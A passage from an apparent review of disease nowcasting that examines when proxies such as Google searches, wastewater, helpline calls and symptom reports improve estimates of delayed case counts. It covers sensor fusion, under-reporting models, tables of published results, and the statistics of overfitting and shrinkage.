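Beesley and colleagues tested the method on simulated dengue counts, with proxies whose correlations with the final count were 0.99, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.13. They varied the share of cases in the first report from 5% to 100%. The proxy with a correlation of 0.80 improved forecasts when the first report contained less than about 70% of cases. The proxy with a correlation of 0.13 increased the average error, although it improved the score for prediction intervals when the first report contained less than about 30% of cases. As a cautious rule, they recommend the method only if the first report contains less than half of the cases and the correlation exceeds 0.50.

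An analyst can use that rule to tell when a proxy is better than leaving the counts uncorrected. For an analyst who has vintages, the relevant comparison would be between the proxy and an ordinary correction for delay, which the rule does not cover. The researchers did not test the proxy method on their real dengue and influenza data.

### Several proxies as measurements of one series

Precision weighting extends to any number of proxies. If each proxy, converted to the target's scale, equals the target plus independent noise, its weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. When errors are correlated, the weights also depend on the covariances, and a proxy that repeats another's errors gets less weight. This approach is called sensor fusion, after the engineering problem of combining readings from several instruments.

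Sensor fusion is closely related to the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a hidden series, which is also used in models such as the factor model of Schiavoni and colleagues. A Kalman filter projects the previous estimate forward and then corrects the projection with new measurements. *Kalman Filter, Sensor Fusion, and Constrained Regression* (2019) explains that sensor fusion is the limiting case in which the projection is so uncertain that it has no weight. An analyst who wants to use past counts must therefore add a prediction from them as another sensor. The paper also proves that if the true values become known later, and the analyst estimates the error covariances from past data, sensor fusion gives the same answer as a constrained regression of the true values on the sensors. For a single location, the constraint is that the weights add up to 1.

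How much several proxies add to an estimate depends mostly on whether their errors are independent. If each proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, its noise variance is 1/0.36 − 1 = 1.78 times the target's variance, by the signal-and-noise formula.

If the errors of five such proxies are independent, averaging the proxies divides the noise variance by five, to 0.36, and the average has a correlation of √(1/1.36) = 0.86 with the target. If the proxies share half of their error variance, averaging reduces only the other half. The noise variance is then 0.89 + 0.89/5 = 1.07, and the correlation is √(1/2.07) = 0.70.

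| Number of proxies | Correlation, independent errors | Gain | Correlation, half of error variance shared | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 36% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 53% | 0.65 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 74% | 0.70 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 92% | 0.72 | 52% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100% | 0.73 | 53% |

When proxies share half of their error variance, an unlimited number of them is no better than two with independent errors. A second search series therefore adds less than a survey or wastewater series of the same quality. The gains in the table are relative to guessing the mean. Over a baseline that already explains 90% of the target's variance, a single proxy would give a gain of 5%, and five would give 9% if they shared half of their error variance or 22% if their errors were independent.

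Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, applied sensor fusion to the 50 US states and the 200 most populous counties from October 2020 to June 2021. Their target was the number of people whose symptoms began on a given day and who would eventually appear in the case reports. They used the same five indicators as McDonald and colleagues, from insurance claims, a Facebook survey and Google searches. The method has four steps:

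1. Estimate past infections from reported cases. The cases reported on day t are, on average, the sum of p_k × I_{t−k} over all delays k, where I_{t−k} is the number of infections whose symptoms began k days earlier and p_k is the probability of a delay of k days. Solving for the infections, a procedure known as deconvolution, works well for past weeks but not for the latest days, because most of those reports are still missing.
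2. For each location and proxy, fit a straight line, I = aX + b, to the infection estimates for about the last 45 days.
3. Put the latest value of the proxy into the fitted line. The result is a sensor, an estimate of infections per 100,000 people. A sixth sensor predicts infections from their own estimated values on three previous days.
4. Combine the available sensors into one estimate.

The separate lines remove differences in scale between places, such as those that arise when people in one county search more or visit doctors less. Because the researchers refitted them every day, the lines could also follow gradual drift.

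For days up to six days in the past, the average of the sensors was more accurate than deconvolution alone. The two were about equal at seven days, and deconvolution was better from eight days onwards, when enough reports had arrived that the sensors added little. The average did not include the deconvolution estimate for the day being estimated, so it could not shift weight to the case reports as they came in. An analyst would have to switch methods after a week. Bergström's model shifts the weight automatically because it includes both the proxy and the partial reports.

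Every sensor, including the one that used only past infection estimates, was better than deconvolution at the short delays, so much of the improvement may have come from simple extrapolation. The average was still more accurate than any single sensor, which suggests that the proxies also helped.

The sensors also made estimates available a day sooner. Reported cases arrived a day late, and the researchers assumed at least one more day between the first symptoms and a report, so deconvolution alone could only estimate cases up to two days earlier. Survey data were available for the previous day. The researchers assumed the same for Google searches, ignoring the publication delay as McDonald and colleagues had done. The claims data lagged by four days, so they did not help with the extra day.

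Jahja and colleagues compared five ways of combining the sensors. An equally weighted average was usually the most accurate. A method based on the Kalman filter, with weights that depended on estimated error covariances, matched the average only in states with at least five locations, where it had more data to pool. Ordinary regression was most often the worst. Unequal weights are better in theory, but the researchers had to estimate them from about 90 days of data, and errors in those estimates probably reduced accuracy more than the weighting improved it. Compared with the individual sensors and deconvolution, the average was rarely the best method in a particular case, but it was never the worst.

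The largest improvement came from a change to the baseline, which helped more than all the proxies did. Deconvolution tends to produce wild swings in the latest days. Forcing the end of the curve to be straight and penalizing daily changes more heavily as the dates approached the present made it much more accurate.

One weakness of the test is that nobody observed the true number of infections, so the researchers compared their nowcasts with estimates they made later from final case reports and national delay probabilities. The patient records needed for these estimates lacked a symptom date in more than half of cases and were almost completely missing for Texas. If a county's delays differed from the national average, the nowcast and the later estimate could both be wrong in the same way, and the comparison would not detect the error.

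Inputs can also appear useful together when they don't separately. One nowcasting model in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) had a mean absolute error of 23.99 without additional data, 24.30 with census data, 24.28 with numerical descriptions of places from an AI model, and 23.59 with both. The improvement is less than 2%, so it may be due to chance. These inputs also describe differences between places more than changes from week to week.

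### A proxy for the chance of being reported

In Brazil, some tuberculosis cases never reach the official records. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* estimates the true number of cases in each year from 2012 to 2014, using a proxy to estimate how the missing share differs between 557 regions. Nowcasts of true case numbers face the same problem, though this estimate is not strictly a nowcast because the missing reports will never arrive.

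The proxy is the proportion of tuberculosis patients who start treatment within a day. Prompt treatment is a sign of a well-resourced local programme, which is also likely to report more of its cases. The model has one part for reporting and one for disease:

- Recorded cases are a binomial draw from the true number of cases, with reporting probability π.
- log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + g(X) + noise, where X is the proxy and g is a smooth curve.
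- The true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean M.
- log M = log(population) + α₀ + social conditions + regional effects.

The social conditions are unemployment, urbanization, crowded housing and the indigenous share of the population. The model outputs a distribution for the true number of cases in each region. If the number of true cases predicted by the disease part, M, and the reporting probability, π, are known, the distribution's average is the recorded number plus (1 − π)M. Suppose a region records 80 cases, π is 0.6, and M is 100. The estimate is 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 120. Dividing 80 by 0.6 would give 133, because it assumes that exactly 60% of cases were reported and ignores the disease part's prediction.

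The average recorded count is πM. The proxy shows which regions probably report more, but the overall level has to come from outside information. The researchers used World Health Organization estimates, which put Brazil's detection rate at 91%, 84% and 87% in the three years. They turned these into a prior of about 88% for a region with average treatment timeliness, with a 95% range of roughly 70% to 96%.

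The model estimated that cases were about two thirds as likely to be reported in regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day as in regions where more than 90% did. It also estimated that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unreported. No complete count exists to check these figures against, so the evidence that the method works comes from simulations.

In the simulations, 100 areas had known true counts, and the reporting probability depended on a variable that the analyst could not see. The model instead used one of several proxies, each more weakly correlated with that variable than the last. Stronger proxies substantially reduced the error in the estimated disease level but barely changed the bias (average error) or the coverage of the 95% intervals. The noise term in the reporting equation accounts for whatever the proxy misses, so a weak proxy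 leads to wider intervals instead of misleadingly narrow ones. However, coverage fell when the prior for the average reporting rate was both narrow and far from the truth.

A proxy in the wrong part of the model did much more harm than a weak one. Putting the variable that affected reporting in the disease part, and the one that affected disease in the reporting part, made the estimates worse than those of a model with neither variable.

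Suppose two regions each have 100 true cases, but one reports 90 and the other reports 60 because its clinics are poorly staffed. If staffing is included in the reporting part of the model, the model can correct both counts to about 100. If staffing is in the disease part, the model attributes the difference in counts to disease. With an average reporting rate of 75%, it estimates 120 cases in the first region and 80 in the second, and an agency might send extra staff to the first region even though the second has the shortage.

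A comparison with the recorded counts would not expose this mistake, because both versions can give nearly the same value of πM. For the same reason, the mistake does little harm if the target is the recorded count. The researchers suggest leaving out a variable if there is serious doubt about where it belongs. The number of tests is hard to place in an epidemic, because more testing finds a larger share of infections, but rising infections also lead more people to get tested.

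### Matching the design to the data

The form of the official data usually narrows the choice of model. ARGO suits an analyst who has many candidate series, doesn't know which ones matter, and works with weekly official totals that are nearly complete when first published. Each of its 104 training weeks requires counts from the 52 weeks before it, so ARGO can't be used for a new disease until there are three years of past counts.

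If early reports are scarce and the records show when each event occurred and when its report arrived, the proxy belongs in a model of the reporting triangle. The Swedish results suggest starting from the target's recent level and using changes in the proxy, unless there is good reason to expect a constant ratio between the proxy and the target. If earlier versions of the data are unavailable, the analyst can instead use the weighted average of Beesley and colleagues, preferably with a weight that reflects the proxy's past accuracy.

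Sensor fusion is convenient when several proxies measure the same illness but arrive on different days or have gaps, because the analyst can average whichever sensors are available. Equal weights are a sensible starting point when only a few months of data are available. A new kind of source is a better addition than a sixth series from insurance claims.

Data on staffing or treatment delays should go in the reporting part of a model. To estimate the true number of cases, the analyst also needs an outside estimate of the average reporting rate, such as one from a survey. A model can have proxies in both parts, and the relationships need not be linear. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), for example, uses machine learning to estimate both the occurrence and the reporting of events from information about each event.

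## How much have real proxies improved nowcasts?

In published tests, adding a proxy to a nowcast has cut its error by as much as two-thirds and has also more than doubled it. In two of the more realistic tests that found a benefit, the proxy reduced mean absolute error by 11% for chikungunya in Rio de Janeiro and by 30% for influenza in the United States. The size of the benefit depended at least as much on how weak the baseline was as on how closely the proxy followed the target.

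### Norovirus in England

*An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated daily norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023–24. The proxy was the number of people reporting various symptoms to NHS 111 online, a health advice service. Every Sunday the models estimated the final counts for the previous seven days. About 80% of the week's cases were in the records by then.

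| Method | Uses partial reports | Uses symptom reports | Weighted interval score | Mean absolute error (cases a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's counts | No | No | 7.73 | 7.73 |
| Time-series model | No | No | 4.57 | 7.18 |
| Time-series model with proxy | No | Yes | 10.28 | 15.36 |
| Epinowcast (delay model) | Yes | No | 3.03 | 4.07 |
| Smooth-curve delay model | Yes | No | 2.29 | 3.39 |

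The model with the proxy did far worse than both models that corrected the partial reports, and worse than repeating last week's counts. Its 90% intervals contained the final count 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the same type of model without the proxy.

The symptom reports may not fully explain the worse nowcasts, because the two time-series models had different settings. The model without the proxy was fitted to the latest 60 days and let the underlying level of cases move by up to about 10% on a typical day. The model with the proxy was fitted to 150 days and limited these movements to about 1%, which probably made it slower to adapt. The researchers chose the settings using four weeks in October, when the winter rise had not yet begun and slow adaptation did little harm.

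Mellor and colleagues suggest that the symptom categories may have been too broad, that other winter infections may have obscured the signal, and that people may not have used the service early enough for it to lead the case counts. Nobody tried adding the symptom reports to a model that also corrected the partial reports. They could have helped such a model most on the latest days of each week, when few case reports were in, and in the week ending 14 January, when both delay models estimated too low because unusually few case reports came in early.

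### Pooling surveillance systems

Influenza forecasters have had more success with extra data, but they have used it differently. *Flusion* (2024) describes the winning model in CDC's 2023–24 influenza forecasting challenge. The model predicted each state's hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, so it is mainly a forecasting model. It averaged the predictions of an autoregressive model and gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees. The autoregressive model was trained only on hospital admissions, while the gradient boosting models were also trained on data from two other influenza surveillance systems. The paper attributes most of the model's success to training a gradient boosting model on several systems and many locations at once.

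Extra data of this kind can help without containing any information about the current week, because it gives the model more past epidemics to learn from. *Transfer Learning using 66 Diseases for Disease Forecasting Applications* (Beesley, Murph and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further, with records that go back to the late 1800s. One of its three forecasting methods takes the latest five weeks of a series, searches a library of past series for the most similar stretches, and uses the median of what happened next as its forecast. A century-old epidemic of another disease can improve such a forecast regardless of its correlation with this week's influenza cases.

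Beesley and colleagues found that adding other data improved the forecasts in 84.9% of the combinations of series and model they considered, although data very different from the target sometimes made the forecasts worse. They also describe another influenza model, by Meyer and colleagues, that used clinic visits to reconstruct a longer history of hospital admissions. That model came fourth in the CDC's challenge in 2022–23 and second in 2023–24.

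In Germany, adding a second surveillance system as an ordinary proxy did not improve forecasts. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026), in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, forecast hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections up to four weeks ahead. They added data on doctor visits for milder respiratory infections, which sometimes rise slightly earlier than admissions. A gradient boosting model performed almost identically with and without the visits, and a neural network became substantially worse with them. Tests on earlier data had already suggested leaving the visits out of the neural network.

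A perfect proxy for the latest weeks' admissions would also have done little for these forecasts. First releases contained about 75% of admissions, and a simple correction for delay estimated the rest. When Wolffram and colleagues replaced the corrected figures with the final ones, one model improved, but the other two became slightly worse at some horizons.

### Wastewater and searches in China

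Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Urban Wastewater Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior to Strengthen Early Warning*, estimated COVID-19 cases from the amount of virus in wastewater, then added searches on Baidu, China's leading search engine. They developed the method in Nanning, using data from February 2023 to January 2024, and tested it in three other cities. The table shows the results of their linear models.

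| City | Root mean squared error, wastewater only | With searches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changsha | 1,249 | 1,042 | 30% |
| Xiamen | 438 | 322 | 46% |
| Nanjing | 425 | 407 | 8% |

These gains are relative to a model without past case counts. That is a serious omission in China, where hospitals report cases electronically within 24 hours, so last week's count would normally be available. Past counts might have provided the same information as the searches. The researchers also fitted a new model to each city's data, so the test shows that the same search terms were useful in other cities, but not that a model fitted in Nanning would work in Xiamen.

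Deng and colleagues chose the three of 126 candidate search terms that most closely tracked the virus in wastewater: "second positive", "ibuprofen" and a phrase about the stages of the illness. This method favours terms that duplicate the wastewater data, whereas terms that tracked the wastewater model's errors might have added more. Adding the searches in Nanning itself raised the share of variance explained from 92% to 94% for reported cases and from 78% to 82% for hospital admissions. A random forest gained only about one percentage point on these measures and lost one point for diagnoses in fever clinics.

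*Comparative Performance of Wastewater, Clinical, and Digital Surveillance Indicators for COVID-19 Monitoring* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker correlations for Baidu searches in a city in southern China. From April 2023 to June 2024, four wastewater measures had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.78 with reported cases, while ten search terms had correlations of only −0.19 to 0.29. The researchers chose the terms for their meaning instead of picking the best of a long list.

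Wastewater and searches differed much less in their correlation with cases over shorter periods. Over the whole 15 months, the share of wastewater samples that tested positive had a correlation of 0.78 with cases, compared with 0.29 for searches for "COVID-19". Within 60-day windows, the median correlations were 0.53 and 0.48. The number of searches per case probably changed over time, which would weaken the correlation over 15 months but not over two. A model that was refitted every few weeks might therefore get more from the searches than the correlation of 0.29 suggests. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether either proxy reduced the error of a nowcast.

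### Chikungunya in Rio de Janeiro

*Faster indicators of chikungunya incidence using Google searches* (Miller, Preis and colleagues, 2022) is an older study that strongly tests a proxy on counts that stay incomplete for weeks. It covers chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, in the city of Rio de Janeiro from 2016 to the start of 2020. On average, the national database contained 26% of cases one week after diagnosis, 50% after two weeks and 74% after four. In the peak week of 2019, doctors diagnosed 2,895 cases, but only 20% of them were in the database by the end of the week.

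The baseline was a reporting-triangle model that Brazil's InfoDengue surveillance system already used. The researchers added one term to it, the logarithm of the week's statewide Google searches for chikungunya. They retrained both versions every week on the data available at the time. They also compared both with a rule of thumb that policymakers use, which ignores the latest weeks and takes the count from three weeks ago as the current one.

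The mean absolute error was 188 cases a week with the rule of thumb, 125 with the baseline and 111 with searches. Correcting for delay cut the error by 63 cases a week, and adding searches cut it by another 14, or 11% of the baseline's error. During epidemics, searches cut the error by 12%. They also made the 95% intervals 8% narrower in epidemics while raising their coverage from 88% to 93%.

Searches helped most when cases were rising. Before the epidemic peaks of 2018 and 2019, they cut the error by 16% and 15%. After the peaks, they cut it by 7% in 2018 but raised it by 4% in 2019. McDonald and colleagues found the opposite pattern for COVID-19 indicators, as did Osthus and colleagues for influenza searches. One possible reason is that the baseline in Rio had few reports to draw on during a rise, but two epidemics are not enough to be sure.

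In 2018, weekly cases passed the epidemic threshold of 104 in week 9. The rule of thumb showed this in week 15, the baseline in week 12 and the model with searches in week 11. Miller and colleagues emphasize that the model with searches gave warning four weeks earlier than the rule of thumb, but three of those weeks came from the correction for delay.

### Helpline calls in Sweden

Spreco, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting (Short-Term Forecasting) of COVID-19 Hospitalizations*, used calls to a nurse helpline to forecast COVID-19 admissions 14 days ahead in Östergötland, a county of about 465,000 people. Each day from 22 March 2020, the researchers multiplied the number of calls about coughs in adults by the recent ratio of admissions to earlier calls, then sent the forecast to the county's health managers.

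Over the first five weeks, the correlation between calls and later admissions ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, and the average percentage error was as high as 28% at first but stayed below 10% from the second week on. In the last week of May, the correlation was between −0.87 and −0.46 and the error between 38% and 47%. By then the county had only about five admissions a day, so chance variation was large relative to the count.

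These correlations are less informative than they look because each covers about two weeks of seven-day averages, which is little more than two independent observations. The correlation will be near 1 if both series are rising and near −1 if one is rising while the other falls. Calls about fever, which the researchers also tested, had a negative correlation in the last week of May but an error of only 14% to 18%. When admissions are nearly flat, a proxy can be close to the right level even if its small movements are in the wrong direction.

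Spreco and colleagues did not compare their predictions with those of a model without the calls. Their predictions probably did better than assuming no change, at least in April. Daily admissions per 100,000 people fell from 3.2–4.5 on 5–11 April to 2.1–2.6 two weeks later, while the call-based predictions had an error of 4% to 6%. A model that extrapolated the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

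### Searches in new outbreaks

In a new outbreak, the baseline has very little past data to use. Aiken, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information*, tested Google searches in five outbreaks, using a simplified version of ARGO with only one past count. The baseline was a regression on that count alone. In the first test, they assumed that complete counts arrived one or two weeks late. The gains in the table are calculated from the root mean squared errors they report.

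| Outbreak | Correlation of one search term with cases | Correlation of search-only estimates with cases | Gain, one-week delay | Gain, two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 0.84 | 0.79 | 44% | 89% |
| Zika, Colombia | 0.80 | 0.78 | 29% | 51% |
| Plague, Madagascar | 0.73 | 0.74 | 11% | −3% |
| Cholera, Yemen | None given | 0.65 | 12% | 14% |
| Ebola, DR Congo | None given | 0.58 | 0% | 5% |

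The correlations for the search-only estimates are for a one-week delay. The 89% gain for yellow fever is mostly due to a very inaccurate baseline, whose typical error was more than twice the average weekly count. With a two-week delay, searches alone did better than searches combined with the past count.

In a second test, the researchers used the official reports as health authorities had released them, with their gaps and later revisions. For the first week without official data, adding search data cut the average absolute error by 46% for Zika, 40% for yellow fever and 18% for plague. It raised the error by 8% for Ebola and made no difference for cholera, where the model apparently did not use the search data. These averages come from 7 to 17 reports per outbreak, and the errors varied widely. Aiken and colleagues suspect that early news coverage distorted the searches for cholera and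 Ebola.

### Google and Twitter on influenza

Two studies from 2014 reached opposite conclusions about Google Flu Trends, Google's estimate of influenza from searches. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat found that it improved nowcasts of the CDC's figures from 2010 to 2013. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski found that it made nowcasts worse on average from 2011 to 2014, while Twitter data improved them.

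Preis and Moat retrained their models every week on the most recent data. Adding searches reduced mean absolute error by 16.0% with 32 weeks of training data, 21.3% with 16 weeks and 52.7% with four. The four-week reduction was the largest because four weeks are too few to learn from past counts, not because searches were more informative in shorter windows. Without searches, the median error was about 0.095 percentage points for the longer windows but 0.137 for the four-week window. With searches, it was between 0.067 and 0.082 for every window they tested.

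Paul and colleagues used a fixed model for each season, with coefficients learned from the other two. The baseline used the three latest CDC figures. For Twitter, software counted messages from people who seemed to have influenza and excluded those that only mentioned it. The table shows the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Model | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past CDC figures | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
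| With Twitter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| With Google Flu Trends | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| With both | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Adding Twitter data lowered the error in all three seasons, although Twitter data alone were less accurate than past CDC figures. Adding Google Flu Trends raised the error from 0.30 to 0.45 in 2012–13, when it greatly overestimated the peak. A model retrained every week could have scaled down the Google Flu Trends estimates, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

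Twitter data reduced the error by 29.6% when the model used CDC's figures as first published, but by only 6.1% when it used the revised figures. Errors in the first figures weakened the baseline and left more for the Twitter data to correct. Preis and Moat used revised figures, so they may have underestimated how much Google Flu Trends would have helped at the time.

### Did higher correlations go with larger gains?

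The table brings together the main results, newest first. MAE is mean absolute error and RMSE is root mean squared error.

| Disease and place | Proxy | Reported correlation | Delay in counts | Baseline | Change in error | Data vintages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory admissions, Germany (forecast) | Doctor visits | None given | 25% missing at first | Same models without visits | None in one model, worse in another | Yes |
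| COVID-19, three Chinese cities | Baidu searches | R² of 0.74–0.83 in Nanning | Not modelled | Wastewater only | RMSE −4% to −27% | No |
| Norovirus, England | Online symptom reports | None given | 20% missing at end of week | Past counts | MAE +114% | Yes |
| COVID-19, southern Chinese city | Wastewater; Baidu searches | 0.57 to 0.78; −0.19 to 0.29 | Up to a day | None | Not tested | No |
| Chikungunya, Rio de Janeiro | Google searches | None given | 50% missing after two weeks | Delay correction | MAE −11% | Yes |
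| COVID-19 admissions, Sweden (forecast) | Calls about coughs | 0.74 to 0.98, later negative | Very short | None | Not tested | Yes, ran live |
| Yellow fever, Zika and plague | Google searches | 0.84, 0.80 and 0.73 | One week, assumed | One past count | RMSE −25%, −16% and −6% | No |
| Influenza, US, 2010–13 | Google Flu Trends | 0.80 (Kendall) | One week, assumed | Past counts | MAE −16% to −53% | No |
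| Influenza, US, 2011–14 | Twitter | None given | One week | Three past counts | MAE −30% | Yes |
| Influenza, US, 2011–14 | Google Flu Trends | None given | One week | Three past counts | MAE 0%, +50% and −13% by season | Yes |

These studies show no clear link between correlation and improvement. The highest correlations come from the Swedish helpline, where nobody measured an improvement, and several of the best tests do not report a correlation. Google Flu Trends both helped and harmed nowcasts of the same CDC figures in overlapping years.

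The five new outbreaks offer a fairer comparison because the method was the same for all of them. Among these, larger gains tended to go with higher correlations. With a one-week delay, ranking the outbreaks by gain gives almost the same order as ranking them by correlation, with only plague and cholera swapped. But five outbreaks is a very small sample, and yellow fever, which had the largest gain, also had a weak baseline.

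The gain is roughly the square of the partial correlation, so the gains also show how misleading the raw correlations were. The raw correlations for yellow fever, Zika and plague were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.73, but the gains with a one-week delay imply partial correlations of about 0.66, 0.54 and 0.33. The yellow fever proxy was therefore about twice as strongly related to the baseline's errors as the plague proxy, though its raw correlation was only slightly higher.

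The weakness of the baseline explains more of the pattern. A longer delay increased the gain in four of the five new outbreaks. Shortening the training window to four weeks more than tripled the reduction in error in Preis and Moat's study, and using unrevised figures made the reduction almost five times as large in the study by Paul and colleagues. The proxy's raw correlation with the target was essentially the same in each comparison.

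### Why the studies are hard to compare

The same nowcast can look better or worse depending on the baseline. The chikungunya model with searches had 41% less error than the policymakers' rule of thumb but only 11% less than the model that corrected for delay. If the researchers had tested it only against the rule of thumb, readers might have credited the searches with the whole 41%. The figures from China have a similar problem, because searches might add much less to a model that already includes past cases.

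The studies also use different measures, with some reporting ordinary correlations and others rank correlations. Preis and Moat report Kendall's tau, which is usually lower. Their value of 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.95 if both series were normally distributed. The time periods range from two weeks in Sweden to nearly four years in the United States. All the correlations are between levels, so they include the shared rise and fall of each epidemic, and none of the studies reports the partial correlation that would predict the gain.

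Several of the studies also used revised data, which can overstate or understate how much a proxy helped. Only the tests that used data vintages (the data as they stood on each past date) show what a health agency would have gained at the time.

Failures are probably missing from the record, because researchers have less reason to publish a paper about a single proxy when it doesn't help. An average of published gains would therefore be too high. The two recent tests that found no benefit appear in papers mainly about something else. Mellor and colleagues compared ways to nowcast norovirus, and Wolffram and colleagues studied how to feed nowcasts into forecasts.

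Announcing a test in advance reduces this problem. Spreco and colleagues set their evaluation rules on 20 March 2020, two days before their first prediction, and reported the poor results from May and June along with the good ones from April. Wolffram and colleagues have preregistered a study of their forecasting system, which has run live since autumn 2024.

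## When does a weak or misleading proxy make a nowcast worse?

A proxy makes a nowcast worse when it adds more error than it removes. This can happen when the model has to estimate the proxy's coefficient from limited data, the analyst picked a series that matched the target only by chance, or the relation between the proxy and the target has changed.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

The model estimates its coefficients from past weeks, so even a useless proxy gets a coefficient slightly above or below zero. The model then adds a multiple of that irrelevant series to every nowcast.

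For ordinary regression with normally distributed data, an exact formula gives this loss of accuracy. Let V be the baseline's mean squared error, and let R² be the share of V that p proxies together would explain if the analyst knew the best coefficients. With a single proxy, R² is the squared partial correlation. The analyst estimates the coefficients from n independent weeks.

1. With the best coefficients, the mean squared error would be σ² = V(1 − R²).
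2. Mistakes in the estimated coefficients add to this. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, prove that the average addition is σ²p / (n − p − 1) for a regression without an intercept. Fitting an intercept costs one more week of data, so the addition becomes σ²p / (n − p − 2).
3. The total is therefore V(1 − R²)(n − 2) / (n − p − 2).
4. This is less than V only if R² > p / (n − 2).

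With 52 weeks of data, one proxy must explain more than 1/50, or 2%, of the variance the baseline leaves unexplained, which requires a partial correlation above 0.14. Ten proxies must together explain more than 20%. If the baseline estimates k coefficients from the same weeks, the threshold rises to p / (n − k − 2) for p proxies and n weeks.

| Number of proxies | Share they must explain | Gain if they explain nothing | Gain if they could explain 30% | The same with 260 weeks |
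|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −2% | 29% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | −11% | 22% | 29% |
| 10 | 20% | −25% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 20 | 40% | −67% | −17% | 24% |
| 40 | 80% | −400% | −250% | 17% |

All columns except the last are for 52 weeks. A single weak proxy can do little damage in this way, but many together can make a nowcast much worse. Sudjianto and Burakov credit the formula to *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983). Breiman and Freedman found that the best number of predictors is a small fraction of the number of data points.

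Useless proxies can look helpful in the data used to fit them. Ten of them will explain about 20% of the variance in the 52 weeks used for fitting, then raise the mean squared error by 25% in new weeks. Some textbook corrections for overfitting assume that future weeks will have new case counts but the same proxy values. These corrections are too small because the proxy values will also change, and *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that new predictor values never reduce the average error of least squares.

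Real surveillance data raise this limit because residuals often persist from week to week. If 52 weeks carry only as much information as 31 independent ones, as in the earlier example, one proxy needs a partial correlation of about 0.19 to improve the nowcast, and ten proxies together need to explain about 34% of the remaining variance. Extreme values also increase the error. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated predictors with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces, the error exceeded the formula's prediction by up to 35% with 12 observations, though the difference shrank as the sample grew. Epidemic series have many quiet weeks and a few very large ones, so the formula probably underestimates the error for short series.

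### Shrinking the coefficients

The usual remedy is to use smaller coefficients than the regression suggests. Suppose the analyst multiplies all the estimated coefficients by a factor c between 0 and 1. This loses some of the proxies' signal but also reduces the effect of the estimation errors. If E is the cost of estimation as a share of V, the combined loss is

(1 − c)²R² + c²E,

which is smallest when c = R² / (R² + E).

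Ten proxies that could explain exactly 20% of the variance break even with 52 weeks of data. R² and E are both 0.2, so the best factor is one half, which cuts the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the gain from zero to 10%. If the proxies are useless, the best factor is zero, which reproduces the baseline.

The analyst doesn't know R², so they also have to use the data to choose the amount of shrinkage, as in ARGO's lasso or in ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. Cross-validation may choose the wrong penalty when there are few weeks of data, so shrinkage reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

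### Systematic errors that leak in

Shrinkage works less well when a proxy's errors look like signal. Paciorek (2018), in *Combining spatial information sources while accounting for systematic errors in proxies*, studied this with maps of air pollution. The target was the monthly average level of fine particles in the air, which ground monitors measure accurately but only in some places. Satellite images and the output of an atmospheric model served as proxies and covered the whole map, but their errors were similar in neighbouring places, just as a search series may run too high for several weeks in a row.

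Paciorek simulated pollution over a 175-by-100 grid with 171 monitors, and repeated each simulation ten times. The main model treated the proxy as the sum of a multiple of the true pollution, a flexible pattern of systematic error, and random noise. It used the monitor data to estimate how much of the proxy was error. A simpler model left out the systematic error. The table shows the mean squared prediction error for three of the proxies.

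| Errors in the proxy | No proxy used | Systematic error modelled | Systematic error ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and systematic | 1.07 | 1.09 | 2.05 |
| Proxy unrelated to pollution | 1.07 | 1.03 | 3.17 |
| Random only | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.52 |

The flexible model mostly screened out the useless proxy, whereas the simpler model treated it as informative and tripled the error. But the flexible model also did not benefit from good proxies. When the only errors were random, it attributed part of the real signal to systematic error and did slightly worse than with no proxy, while the simpler model halved the error. In the first row, using the proxy brought no improvement even though its median correlation with true pollution was 0.67. The model gave the proxy less weight than its true relation to pollution justified, yet some of the proxy's error still "leaks" into the predictions, as Paciorek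 puts it. With only 40 monitors, where a proxy should help most, the error was 1.67 with the proxy and 1.51 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In real data, the satellite proxy had a correlation of 0.58 with the monitors, but its estimated coefficient was almost zero in every month and the predictions barely changed. The atmospheric model had a correlation of 0.52 and did more harm. Using it raised the root mean squared error from 1.22 to 1.58 for yearly averages at monitors in thinly populated areas.

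These are maps, not weekly counts, but nowcasts have the same problem. A smooth rise in a proxy could be signal or error, and only data on the target can show which. But a nowcast needs the proxy most when there is little data on the target.

### The best of a thousand

An analyst who tries many proxies and keeps the best will find a good one even if they are all useless. If a series is unrelated to the target and both are normally distributed, the squared correlation in n independent weeks follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes. With 52 weeks, a typical chance correlation is about 0.14 in either direction. The highest of many is much larger:

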